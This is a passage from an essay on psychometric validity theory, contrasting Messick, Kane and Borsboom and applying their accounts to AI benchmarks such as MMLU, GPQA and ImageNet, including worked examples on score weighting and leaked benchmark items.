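### A test with good correlations and no theory

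Suppose a company sells a test in which people plan delivery routes on a map, and presents the scores as a measure of planning ability. The test correlates .64 with an established planning test, .10 with vocabulary, and .50 with how well dispatchers later do their jobs. The results are similar in several countries. Nobody has studied how people solve the items.

Messick could judge this interpretation to be fairly well supported. The company would have to justify the lack of evidence about processes and scoring, but it could cite external and generalizability evidence.

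On the causal account, the test is either valid for planning ability or it isn't, and the correlations do not show which. If planning ability correlates .8 with each of the two planning tests and is all they have in common, the tests will correlate .8 × .8 = .64. But they will also correlate .64 if both use maps and all they have in common is instead speed at reading maps, which correlates .8 with each of them.

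Messick would want to rule out map reading as a rival explanation. He and Borsboom might therefore recommend the same next study, such as teaching some people to read maps first and seeing whether their scores rise. If nobody ran it, Messick could say that the interpretation has a good deal of validity so far, while Borsboom would say that there is some evidence of validity but nobody knows whether the test is valid. The difference is partly one of wording, but Messick's version makes it easier for the company to skip the study.

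### A good measure with a harmful use

Suppose a reading test measures reading accurately, and a school uses it to send weak readers to classes where nobody teaches them to read. On the causal account, the test is valid and the school's policy is bad. Messick would say almost the same about what the scores mean, and would treat the harm as a matter of social policy, but he would also count it against the testing programme when judging the test's use.

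The accounts differ more over the history test written in difficult English. Suppose a school uses it to place pupils, and some who know a lot of history end up in the lowest class. For Messick, this harm counts against the test's validity because it comes from irrelevant variance, and the misplaced pupils may be what first alerts the tester to the problem. On the causal account, the test is valid for history as well as for English because it responds to knowledge of history. Borsboom would add that the test is biased, but he treats bias as separate from validity. His position is consistent, but a head teacher who heard only that the test was valid would be badly misled.

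### Kane's argument-based version

Messick's definition covers so much that testers complained they did not know where to begin or when to stop. From 1992, Michael Kane developed a more practical version. The tester first writes an interpretation/use argument, which lays out the chain of inferences from people's answers to a conclusion or decision, and the assumptions behind each inference. The tester then builds a validity argument by checking whether those assumptions hold. If one inference fails, the conclusion is unsupported, even if the evidence for the other inferences is strong.

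In one example, Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick pointed out that none of them covered the use of a total score, which lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. A student with 10 points for equations and 2 for fractions gets the same total as a student with 6 for each, although they may need different courses. Kane's method can miss a problem if nobody lists the relevant assumption. Shepard still regards the method as a clear answer to the complaint that the broad definition is impractical, because it directs effort to the claims that most need checking, including those about consequences.

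The amount of evidence Kane requires depends on how much someone claims about the scores. Hathcoat's example is a set of twenty items about statistical hypothesis testing. To interpret the scores as showing what students learned in a course, it may be enough to compare the items with the course's objectives. Interpreting the scores as a measure of statistical aptitude would take much stronger evidence. Kane does not require the attribute to exist unless the interpretation implies that it does. He also argued in 2009 that one can find out whether someone can do a job without understanding in depth how they do it.

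In his 2006 comment *In Praise of Pluralism*, printed with *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Kane accepted the causal interpretation as one option among several but doubted that psychologists could often justify it. Most of them have no formal theory of the attribute, so they choose tasks that seem suitable and fit a standard latent variable model to the answers. The resulting scale gets its meaning mainly from those tasks, and calling it "intelligence" does not justify any further conclusions.

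Kane thought that explaining how an attribute produces its effects is "one of the last steps in a research program". He compared this with the history of the metre. Physicists once defined the metre by a metal bar in Paris, which was adequate at the time, and adopted a definition based on theory when they needed one.

He returned to the subject in *Causal Interpretations of Psychological Attributes* (2017), a commentary on another researcher's work. A published rejoinder objected that he was resisting causal theories of tests merely because causal claims are hard to establish, which is a separate question from whether they are true. Its author compared this resistance to behaviourism's mistake of trying to limit psychology to observable behaviour. The rejoinder also pointed to ways of testing such theories, including checking the fit of a latent variable model and interviewing people about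 how they chose their answers.

The rejoinder is right that something can be true even if nobody can establish it, just as somebody wrote an anonymous pamphlet even though historians may never find out who. But Kane's point about the order of research is still good. If a causal explanation comes last, people will use a test for years before anyone knows whether it is valid, and they need some way to tell well-supported tests from poorly supported ones. Supporters of the causal account can grade the evidence much as Kane does, as long as they call the result validation rather than validity.

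### Did Messick define validation?

In *Frankenstein's validity monster*, Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) argue that Messick replaced a question about truth with a question about evidence. Later theorists added the question of whether it is right to use the test. Borsboom and Wijsen assign these three questions to ontology, epistemology and ethics, and see no way to combine the answers into one judgment. The social benefits of using an IQ test, for example, do not make it a better measure. They also quote the testing specialist Gregory Cizek, who found no evidence that anyone had successfully produced the integrated summary that the unified view calls for.

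The complaint about truth and evidence seems correct. Evidence for an interpretation is evidence that it is true, so Messick's definition relies on some prior idea of what would make the interpretation true.

Messick answered critics who said that values overburden the concept of validity by arguing that values were always part of testing, because people choose which attributes to measure, what to call them and what to do about the scores. Kane defended the *Standards* on similar grounds when Borsboom criticised their treatment of bias. Employers and test publishers rely on the *Standards* for guidance, and a test that predicts differently for different groups is a serious problem for them, whatever this shows about measurement. Even so, including use in the definition has not changed practice much. According to *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*, the discussion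 has concentrated on the uses that test developers intend.

This defence shows that someone has to judge how a test is used, but not that this judgment needs the same name as the claim that the test measures something. In 1975 Messick himself asked separately whether a test is a good measure and whether anyone should use it for the proposed purpose. He called the first question scientific and the second ethical, and warned against treating an answer to the first as an answer to both. It seems clearer to keep the two questions separate.

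Borsboom and Wijsen acknowledge that the narrower definition has its own practical problem. Most educational tests mix knowledge from different fields, so it is hard to say which single attribute they should be valid for.

### Frameworks for AI evaluation

Two recent frameworks apply this tradition to AI. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim someone wants to make about a system. They ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct such as reasoning. They then ask whether the benchmark measures what the claim is about.

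Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer who claims only that a system answers such questions accurately mainly has to show that the questions cover the subjects well and that the result holds in other settings, because the benchmark measures this accuracy directly. A claim that GPQA scores predict results on doctoral qualifying exams requires evidence of that relationship. A claim about general reasoning requires much more, including evidence that the scores correlate with other measures of reasoning and not with measures of unrelated abilities, such as memorisation. Ideally, this evidence would draw on a nomological network for the capabilities of AI systems, which Salaudeen and colleagues say nobody has yet built.

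They use five forms of validity: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. They take much of this from Messick, but they do not put everything under construct validity, and their list has no separate counterpart to his substantive aspect. Like the theorists Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, they think a score that reliably predicts something can be valid for that use even if people disagree about the construct, though Borsboom would only call that good prediction.

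Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, follow Kane. They write the basic pattern as

M ∧ A → I,

where M is the measured scores, A the additional assumptions, and I the inference someone wants to draw. Researchers first state the inference, then specify the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and finally narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

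Suppose a model solves 90% of 1,000 word problems. If the problems are a random sample and weren't used to build the model, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about one percentage point. The model would probably solve between 88% and 92% of further problems from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step generalization. Extrapolation to other sets of problems requires evidence that the model performs as well on them. Conceptualization, the step to arithmetic problem-solving in general, requires an argument that the problems represent that ability. A decision to buy the model also depends on costs and benefits. More problems of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but not help with the later steps.

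Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the method to ImageNet, a benchmark that tests how well programs identify what is in a photograph. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When researchers later rebuilt the test with new photographs, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is more reliable for finding which models classify images best than for predicting how many errors they will make elsewhere, and this conclusion doesn't require a theory of how the models recognise images.

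For claims about a language model's capabilities, they also require a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others, along with test items that represent what the theory links to it. This brings them closer to Borsboom, although they doubt that researchers understand language models well enough to supply such a theory. They regard the causal account and Kane's as complementary, with the causal account describing what validity is and Kane's describing how to argue for it. This resolves much of the dispute, but the two accounts still lead to different conclusions about the history test.

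Bean and colleagues examined what benchmark makers do in practice. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 by hand.

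The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper. Two people independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate. They also leave out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a key. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and a similar share compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

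Bean and colleagues write that, for many phenomena, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. Their advice on this point mostly concerns contamination, such as checking whether test items appear in training data and holding some items back. They based their questions on face, predictive, content, ecological, convergent and discriminant validity, none of which directly concerns response processes. They do not report in their main results how many benchmark makers had studied how models arrived at their answers.

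## Whether the attribute exists

On the causal account, a test given to a language model cannot be valid for a trait the model does not have, however sensible the scores look. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise researchers who give language models human personality and intelligence tests and read the scores as they would a person's. They compare this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which may return a number even though the robot has no pulse.

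A model can get plausible scores on a personality questionnaire by giving the same answer to every item. These questionnaires reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with a statement about being quiet lowers the score for extraversion. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average of 3 falls within the range of average human scores on five traits in one reference sample, 2.89 to 3.66. Sühr and colleagues report that some models repeat the same answer like this. They also accept that nobody can prove that models lack a personality, so whether models have one remains an open question.

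### What realism requires

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden published their definition of validity in 2004. A year earlier, their paper *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* defended the realism behind it. A realist about intelligence thinks that it exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist thinks that it is a product of the human mind and need not exist apart from measurement. An operationalist thinks that it is nothing more than the score.

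Operationalism has trouble with ordinary testing. If the attribute is just the score on a set of items, then items a and b measure one attribute and items b and c measure another. Many tests are adaptive, meaning a computer gives harder items to people who are doing well. An operationalist would have to say that two people who saw different items were tested on different attributes, so nobody could compare their scores.

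The main argument against constructivism is that test scores can put people in the wrong order only if there is a true order. Suppose John gets a higher IQ score than Jane. A tester will conclude that John is probably more intelligent but will allow that the scores may have the order wrong, and latent variable theory gives a probability for this mistake. Borsboom and colleagues quote Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist".

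The argument shows what testers assume when they estimate somebody's intelligence, but neither the argument nor a good statistical fit shows that the assumption is true. In 1978 a researcher named Wood had people toss coins and treated each toss as the answer to an item. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, although no coin-tossing ability produced them. The Rasch model is a standard latent variable model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's level of the attribute and the item's difficulty. Good fit also doesn't establish what kind of thing an attribute is. The correlations that support five continuous personality traits would support six distinct types of person equally well.

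A realist about an attribute can still have considerable doubts about theories of it. A physicist can believe in electrons and also think every current theory of them is an idealisation. A real attribute may also change, as mood does over an afternoon, or depend on social convention. Income exists only because people have money and contracts, but differences in income still cause differences in how people answer a question about income.

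The attribute may be absent from any single respondent. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that stable traits such as general intelligence may be emergent properties of a population, which is a much weaker kind of existence than the word "realism" suggests. The differences between people must come from something in their heads, but it need not be the same thing in each head. Two people with the same level of intelligence may fail the same item, one because of a poor memory for patterns and the other because of trouble imagining rotations.

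### Reflective and formative models

A psychologist who measures dominance might ask people whether they would make a good military leader and whether they try to control others. The usual model of such a test is reflective, which means that the attribute explains the answers:

Xᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ,

where Xᵢ is the answer to item i, θ is dominance, λᵢ is the strength of its effect on that item, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. In a formative model the arrows point the other way. For socioeconomic status, which Borsboom treats as an index, the model is

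Z = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ,

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are income, education and neighbourhood, the γs are their weights, and ζ is a remainder. If the researcher leaves out ζ, then Z is exactly the weighted sum and nothing more.

The reflective model predicts that answers to the items will correlate, except among people who are equally dominant, while the formative model makes no prediction about how income and education correlate. Removing an item from a dominance questionnaire leaves a slightly less precise measure of the same attribute, but removing neighbourhood from the status index produces a different index.

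Researchers may have good reasons to use an index. For example, they can look for the weights that best predict health and test whether a single total predicts it as well as the three parts do separately. Borsboom and colleagues point out that even if it did, this would not show that status exists apart from its components. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* defends composites of this kind and proposes proper uses for them. Researchers still disagree about which constructs are composites. *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, by Brauer, Day and Graham, argues that socioeconomic status could be a real entity behind its indicators, a composite of them, or a "measurement fiction", their term for a label on correlated things that have no unified cause.

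A total score can be an estimate of an attribute that caused the answers, or just a sum of the answers. Testers add them up either way, so the scoring cannot show whether the attribute exists.

### An average over chemistry and law

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, tests knowledge of many academic subjects. Its makers offered it as a measure of the knowledge models acquire in training, but later writers have described it as a measure of general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues count 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. If each question counts equally, law makes up 85% of the combined score for these two subjects.

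Suppose a benchmark has nearly six times as many law questions as chemistry questions. Model A answers 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions correctly, while model B gets 70% and 95%. A leads by 84% to 74% if we average over questions, but B leads by 82.5% to 70% if we average over subjects. Neither average is wrong. A law firm might prefer the first, but there is no obvious reason to treat law as nearly six times as good an indicator of general intelligence as chemistry. Whoever compiled the questions chose the weights, as a sociologist chooses how to weight income and education.

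Sühr and colleagues also find it absurd to say that training a model further on legal questions raises its general intelligence. That training would still raise the model's average score. The example is a good objection to treating every gain in the average as a gain in a general attribute, but it does not prove that no such attribute exists. Coaching raises scores on some IQ tests too, and a defender of general intelligence would say that coaching changes the εs in the reflective model but not θ.

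Better evidence for a common attribute would be that models which do well in law also tend to do well in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues suggest that such correlations between benchmarks may arise simply because developers train some models with much more computing power than others, which allows for larger models and more text. A larger collection of text probably contains more chemistry and more law, so the two scores would rise together even if knowledge of chemistry and knowledge of law were separate inside the model.

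On the causal account, MMLU would be valid for the computing power used in training, since differences in computing power cause differences in the scores. Developers already know how much computing power they used and do not need a benchmark to measure it. To interpret the average score as a measure of general ability, they need evidence that training increases some attribute that in turn improves the answers in every subject. Without that evidence, it is safer to describe the average as an index of performance on a particular mixture of questions. Such an index can still rank models usefully, and the separate chemistry score may be a valid measure of chemistry knowledge.

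### Abilities that affect one another

Human intelligence tests raise a similar problem. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists often explain this by a general factor, *g*, that affects performance on all of them. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) showed that the same pattern could arise without *g*. In its mutualism model, abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary may find it easier to follow an arithmetic lesson, and practice in arithmetic may improve the child's reasoning.

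A simplified version with four abilities shows how this works. Each person has a separate starting capacity K for each ability, and across people these capacities are uncorrelated and equally spread. Growth stops when each ability equals its own capacity plus a fifth of the sum of the other three:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.2 × (sum of the other three x's).

Any two of the abilities then correlate .67 across people. A factor analysis would fit these correlations perfectly with a single factor that has an effect of .82 on each ability, since .82 × .82 ≈ .67. But the example contains no general ability, and the correlations come entirely from the links between abilities.

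In principle, an experiment could tell the two explanations apart. If the abilities strengthen each other as in this example, raising one of a child's capacities by a point would raise the corresponding ability by 1.25 points and each of the other three by 0.42. If *g* were the only connection between the abilities, improving one directly would not improve the others.

| | Common cause | Index | Mutual influence |
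|---|---|---|---|
| Why the parts correlate | one attribute affects them all | they may not correlate | the parts affect one another |
| Effect of improving one part directly | no change in the others | depends on the parts | the others improve too |
| What the total is | an estimate of the attribute | a summary | a summary |

Models with direct links between abilities have fitted several sets of intelligence-test data better than established models with a *g* factor, and simulations suggested that greater flexibility alone did not explain the better fit. These results do not rule out common causes, such as shared genes, operating alongside mutualism.

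Borsboom himself became a leading advocate of this way of thinking. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously*, argue that if mutualism is correct, *g* is an index with no causal role, so searching for it in the genes or the brain would be useless. An intelligence test's total score would be just a weighted sum, and the choice of weights would depend mainly on how well they predict.

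He also applies the idea to mental disorders. On the common-cause view, depression causes both insomnia and fatigue. On the network view, insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue makes it hard to concentrate, and poor concentration may lead to trouble at work, worry and more insomnia. "Depression" is the name for this network of symptoms. On this view, a doctor who asks about each symptom and adds up the answers has a useful count, but has not detected a hidden condition that produced them all.

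### What remains of the 2004 definition

The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma objected in 2006 that the causal theory of validity was far too strong, given how immature psychological constructs are. He proposed treating constructs as organising principles that specify which behaviours belong together. In *Psychological Constructs as Organizing Principles*, Borsboom later interpreted latent variable models in a way that fits this proposal. He now agrees with Sijtsma that psychologists often cannot produce the theory his programme called for, and he finds networks closer to how psychologists think.

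This is a large concession about psychology, but the definition can still hold. It sets the conditions for a test to be valid for an attribute, and does not imply that the attribute in a test's title exists. If mutualism is correct, IQ tests are not valid for *g*, because there is no *g*. The vocabulary items may still be valid for vocabulary, and the memory items for memory. But mutualism contradicts Borsboom's earlier claim that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores, which he had thought not very controversial.

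Some properties of a network could also meet both conditions. People might differ, for example, in how strongly their abilities reinforce one another. In the four-ability example, someone whose capacities are all 10 has abilities of 25. If the links had a strength of 0.25 instead of 0.2, the same capacities would produce abilities of 40. Differences in link strength would then cause differences in test scores, and the test would be valid for link strength, though it could not separate link strength from the capacities. *Measurement targets for network constructs in psychopathology* (Van Bork, Lunansky and Borsboom, 2024) examines what a test can measure when the construct is a network.

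A looser definition of validity makes this easier to accept. *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) describes validity as whether an instrument is sensitive to variation in a targeted attribute. The target could be a single symptom, the strength of a link between symptoms, or a common cause, but not the total score. Testers who accept the network view therefore have to name a more specific target than "intelligence" or "depression", or acknowledge that they are computing an index.

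### Freiesleben's case against realism about models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the existence condition is too demanding for research on language models. Human reasoning has at least a plausible connection to biological and cognitive mechanisms, although philosophers dispute even that. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning, and he puts the burden of proof on the realist.

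A realist might try to meet this burden by finding the mechanisms behind a capability. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a model's internal workings, have located components tied to particular places, to particular objects and to addition. Freiesleben thinks these findings support realism about some small capabilities, but says nobody has found a robust match between internal structures and something as broad as reasoning. He also considers the fallback view that a capability is just a pattern of behaviour. He replies that one pattern of behaviour does not usually cause another, so this view does not supply the causal link the theory requires.

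The realist could instead say that nobody should speak of measuring capabilities in language models. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict. People find the vocabulary useful for describing models, predicting their behavior and evaluating them, and its usefulness does not depend on metaphysics. Messick's and Kane's approach also avoids the metaphysics, but Freiesleben thinks it offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

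He therefore recommends returning to Cronbach and Meehl's approach. Researchers would begin with a theory of how capabilities are related. His example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. They would then build a benchmark for each task, such as solving syllogisms or continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. They would check that independent benchmarks for the same task agree, and combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning. Finally, they would check across many models whether reasoning scores rise with working memory scores and are unrelated to emotional intelligence scores, as they should be.

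If the correlations differ from what the theory predicts, either the benchmarks or the theory may be flawed. Some studies suggest that models can do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which does not fit the human pattern. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature, but he allows that reasoning may relate to other capabilities differently in models than in people. He prefers to start from the human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

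### How a causal theorist can reply

Freiesleben's doubt about internal attributes applies to a stronger realism than the one Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2003. They did not require a component called intelligence inside each person. By the same standard, reasoning could exist as a dimension on which models differ, even if no two models reason by the same mechanism. But if the dimension can be described only as whatever makes the scores differ, using it to explain the scores is circular. Borsboom and colleagues admit that most latent variables cannot be identified independently of their indicators, and they regard this as a problem for any causal account of measurement.

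The narrowness of interpretability findings is a weaker objection than it seems, because it concerns validation, not validity. But this distinction doesn't help a developer who has to describe a model now, and Freiesleben's point about the burden of proof still applies to anyone who claims to know that the benchmark is valid.

Under the causal account, developers can still make claims about a model's capabilities. Borsboom allows both indexes and tests that only predict. A developer can report that a model solved 80% of a set of syllogisms, and that models with such scores usually complete tax forms correctly, without claiming to have measured an attribute called reasoning. Such reports cover most of the practical uses Freiesleben wants to protect. They do not justify using the word "reasoning", because it leads people to expect the other abilities of a person who reasons well.

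The main disagreement is about reference. Borsboom argued that a loose network of correlations fits too many attributes to single one out. Freiesleben answers that this problem comes from the small networks psychologists have used. Giving the same model dozens of benchmarks is easy, whereas few people can be given dozens of tests, so research on models could support much richer networks.

More benchmarks would help if researchers chose them to distinguish between the candidate explanations. A hundred positive correlations among tests of reasoning, memory and knowledge would fit a common reasoning ability, mutual influence between abilities, or more computing power in training. Testing the prediction that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence would be more informative. If computing power improves everything, scores for those two should rise together, so a correlation near zero would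 count against computing power as the sole explanation. But if the scores do rise together, Freiesleben's method allows researchers to revise the theory, and so redefine "reasoning", when they may have measured something else.

His reasoning score is also awkward because he defines it as a weighted average of task scores, which makes it an index unless something else explains why the tasks go together. The general factor in the human theory might explain this, but he treats it as an optional part of the network and does not insist that it is real.

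Freiesleben anticipates the objection that correlations are not enough. He replies that a causal structure, if one exists, will produce systematic correlations, so a match with the network is at least a necessary condition. If none exists, he argues, the match still partly supports using human terms. The first claim is roughly right, although real effects can cancel out or go unnoticed when respondents hardly differ. The second is reasonable as long as people use the terms to predict results like those already observed. The match gives much less reason to trust the terms in a new setting, because a correlation that came from similar training may disappear when developers train models differently.

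Experiments could provide stronger evidence than the correlations each side cites. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can alter and retest a model, control what it learns from, and train it further on a chosen task, which psychologists can rarely do with people. Researchers could train copies of one model on syllogisms, working-memory tasks or unrelated text, using equal computation for each, and then test every copy on the full set of benchmarks. Improvement only on the trained task would suggest separate skills. If training on syllogisms also improved performance on planning and number sequences, but not factual recall, that would be some evidence of a shared capability, although researchers would still have to rule out separate skills that help one another and improvements in general test-taking.

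## How much variation the attribute must cause, and among whom

Even if language models do differ in arithmetic skill, a benchmark of word problems is valid for that skill only if those differences cause differences in the scores. Borsboom and colleagues did not specify how large the effect has to be, so a bathroom scale could count as a test of height, because height affects weight. It is also unclear whether the effect has to occur inside each respondent or only among respondents who differ. Both gaps matter for benchmarks because skill usually has some effect on a model's score, even when much of the score is due to other causes.

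### Two readings of the causal condition

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, considers two extreme readings. The strict reading requires that all differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores, and that nothing else does. The loose reading requires only that some differences in the attribute cause some of the differences in the scores.

The strict reading suits a mercury thermometer. Within its range, every rise in temperature lifts the mercury, and changes in air pressure don't affect a good thermometer. But no intelligence test could meet this standard. A test with 20 items has only 21 possible totals, so two people whose intelligence differs slightly will often get the same score. Motivation, mood and the ability to concentrate also affect the total. The strict reading rules the test out even if these factors are unrelated to intelligence and add only random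 error. It would also rule out a medical test that misses one case in a hundred. A definition that makes the best available tests invalid is of little use to people choosing between tests.

The loose reading has the opposite fault. In some economies, more intelligent people probably earn somewhat more, and people who earn more travel more for pleasure. Differences in intelligence then cause some of the differences in travel, so an accurate survey of leisure travel would count as a valid test of intelligence on this reading. Suppose that one standard deviation more intelligence raises income by 0.3 standard deviations, and one standard deviation more income raises travel by 0.4. Through this route, one standard deviation more intelligence raises travel by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations, and intelligence accounts for 1.4% of the variance in travel. No psychologist would use the survey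 as an intelligence test, and Larroulet Philippi thinks they are right not to. The further an effect lies down a causal chain, the more other things usually influence it.

Economists have found that exam scores respond to the calories in school lunches and to air pollution and temperature on the day of the exam. On the loose reading, where any effect on scores is enough for validity, an exam is a valid test of all three.

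### Valid but bad

Borsboom and his co-authors distinguish valid tests from good ones. Larroulet Philippi anticipates that they could therefore reply that the travel survey is a valid but terrible test of intelligence, and that this sounds absurd only because people expect valid tests to be good.

He points out that validity and quality are fully separate only on the loose reading. A test that met the strict reading would have to be perfectly reliable, because two people with the same intelligence could get different scores only if something else affected the scores. Requiring a stronger effect than the loose reading does therefore makes validity depend partly on quality.

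He accepts that theorists may redefine a word, but he sees no benefit here. Researchers want measurements that support sound conclusions, and a test that is valid but bad supports them no better than an invalid one. The redefinition could also cause confusion. Critics who call a test biased usually mean that nobody should trust it, but under the new definition they would have to add that it is still valid.

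The second objection seems right, but the first overlooks a benefit. A single word problem might correlate only .2 with arithmetic skill. If 100 such problems have nothing but skill in common, their total score correlates .90 with skill, because the other influences largely cancel out. If skill had no effect on the items, adding more of them would never help. A tester who knows that a weak effect exists may therefore have reason to lengthen the test. Adding questions would not fix the travel survey, since more questions about holidays would mostly pick up the same differences in income.

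Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, avoids much of the trouble by making a weaker claim, that a causal link from the attribute to the score is necessary for valid measurement but not sufficient. We then don't have to call the travel survey valid, but we can still rule out tests that lack this link.

This condition is weak, but Eronen argues that many psychological tests may still fail it. "Impaired concentration", for example, can mean that a patient's mind goes blank, that unwelcome thoughts intrude, or that the patient drifts off topic. If these have different causes and effects, no single thing called impaired concentration produces the answers to a questionnaire about it. A benchmark's makers could likewise treat several different things as one and call it "reasoning".

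### Why a fixed threshold fails

Larroulet Philippi rejects the compromise of requiring a moderately strong effect. Their argument is that no single threshold could be right, because people use the same test for different purposes, and some require a stronger effect than others.

His example is the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has seventeen questions about mood, sleep, suicidal thoughts and other signs of depression. Suppose that depression has a substantial effect on the answers. Under suitable conditions, researchers can use the scale to find out which of two regions has more depression, but they may go wrong if they use it to test a drug. If a sleeping pill lowers patients' sleep scores by four points without changing their depression, their totals also fall by four points, and the pill looks like an antidepressant. If the threshold is low enough for the scale to meet it when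 comparing regions, the scale will also meet it when testing drugs.

Larroulet Philippi argues that replacing the threshold with degrees of validity, where each purpose requires a certain degree, also fails because one test can be better than another for one purpose and worse for a different one. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed. Test A identifies all 100 but also wrongly identifies 270 of the others. Test B identifies only 70 of the 100 and no one else. A doctor should use A to rule depression out, since everyone with depression tests positive, and B to confirm it, since everyone who tests positive has depression.

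In medical terms, A has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 70%, and B has the reverse. One standard measure of the strength of a cause C on an effect E is

P(E | C) − P(E | not C),

where C is depression and E is a positive result. This equals sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 for both tests. The measure gives them the same grade although they suit different patients. Often they could even be the same questionnaire with a lower or higher cut-off.

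Larroulet Philippi concludes that a test is valid only for a purpose. This resembles Messick's view, but Larroulet Philippi asks whether the test in fact serves the purpose, while Messick asked how well the evidence supports using it. He is also closer than he may appear to Borsboom, who also denied that anyone could rank tests by their validity. Larroulet Philippi invites readers who separate validity from quality to treat his argument as one about quality. On that reading, the argument does not refute the loose definition, but it shows that people learn little from being told that a test meets it.

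Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, keep a causal definition of validity but add a requirement of strength, so that a test measures an attribute validly if and only if the attribute has a sufficiently strong effect on the outcomes. They distinguish the validity potential of a test from the realised validity of particular scores. For example, a personality questionnaire may be capable of measuring extraversion well but still produce poor measurements in a study where most people answered carelessly. They hope the distinction will lead researchers to report evidence about their own samples instead of relying on a test's reputation.

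The word "sufficient" raises Larroulet Philippi's question of what the effect must be sufficient for, and any answer probably has to mention a purpose. The distinction between potential and realised validity is more helpful, especially for benchmarks, because the same items can work well at first and stop working well once their answers become public.

### A benchmark with leaked items

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's items has leaked into a model's training data. The model recalls the answers to a share m of the leaked items and gets all of those right. It solves each of the remaining items with probability p, which depends on its skill. Its expected score is then

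S = (1 − c)p + c[m + (1 − m)p] = p + cm(1 − p).

If p rises by a small amount, S rises by (1 − cm) times that amount. Recall weakens the effect of skill on the score, but removes it only if the model recalls the answer to every item.

Suppose 40% of a benchmark's items have leaked, so c = 0.4. A model with p = 0.5 that recalls 90% of the leaked items scores 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.68. A more skilled model with p = 0.6 that recalls none scores 0.60. The less skilled model scores eight points higher, and it would still tie with the other if its p were 0.375.

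Skill affects both scores. If training raised each model's p by 0.1, the first model's score would rise by 0.064 and the second's by 0.1. On the loose reading, the benchmark is valid for arithmetic skill among these models, even though it ranks the two models in the wrong order. On the strict reading, it is invalid because recall also affects the scores. If c and m are both 1, every model scores 100% regardless of its skill, and the benchmark is invalid on either reading.

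Whether the leak matters depends on what someone wants to know. If all the models recall the same share of the leaked items, their scores are closer together than they should be but still in the right order. A developer who tests one model before and after a change can also rely on the direction of the difference if the change does not affect recall. Someone choosing between two models from different companies has much less reason to trust the scores, because the companies may have used different training data.

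The effect of the leak also depends on which models people compare. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of model, with these scores:

| | Recalls no leaked items | Recalls 90% of leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| p = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.744 |

Among these models, skill accounts for about 20% of the variance in scores and recall for 79%. If the two levels of p were 0.2 and 0.9 instead, skill would account for about 89%. The items, the leak and the models' recall are the same in both groups. A threshold on the share of variance would therefore make the benchmark valid for models of very unequal skill and invalid for close rivals, where buyers usually need the most help choosing.

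In Higgins and colleagues' terms, the items may have good validity potential while the scores have little realised validity. The same items could still produce good measurements of people, or of a model whose developers had removed them from its training data. Larroulet Philippi makes a similar point about mercury thermometers, which do not work below mercury's freezing point. He also notes that researchers who validate an anxiety questionnaire in France do not assume that a translation will work in Chile. Any claim that a test is valid therefore has to specify the respondents, even on an account that ignores purposes.

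### Differences between respondents and changes within one

In their 2003 paper on latent variables, Borsboom and colleagues argued that an attribute can cause differences among respondents without having an effect within each respondent. They would not say, for example, that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers to an IQ test.

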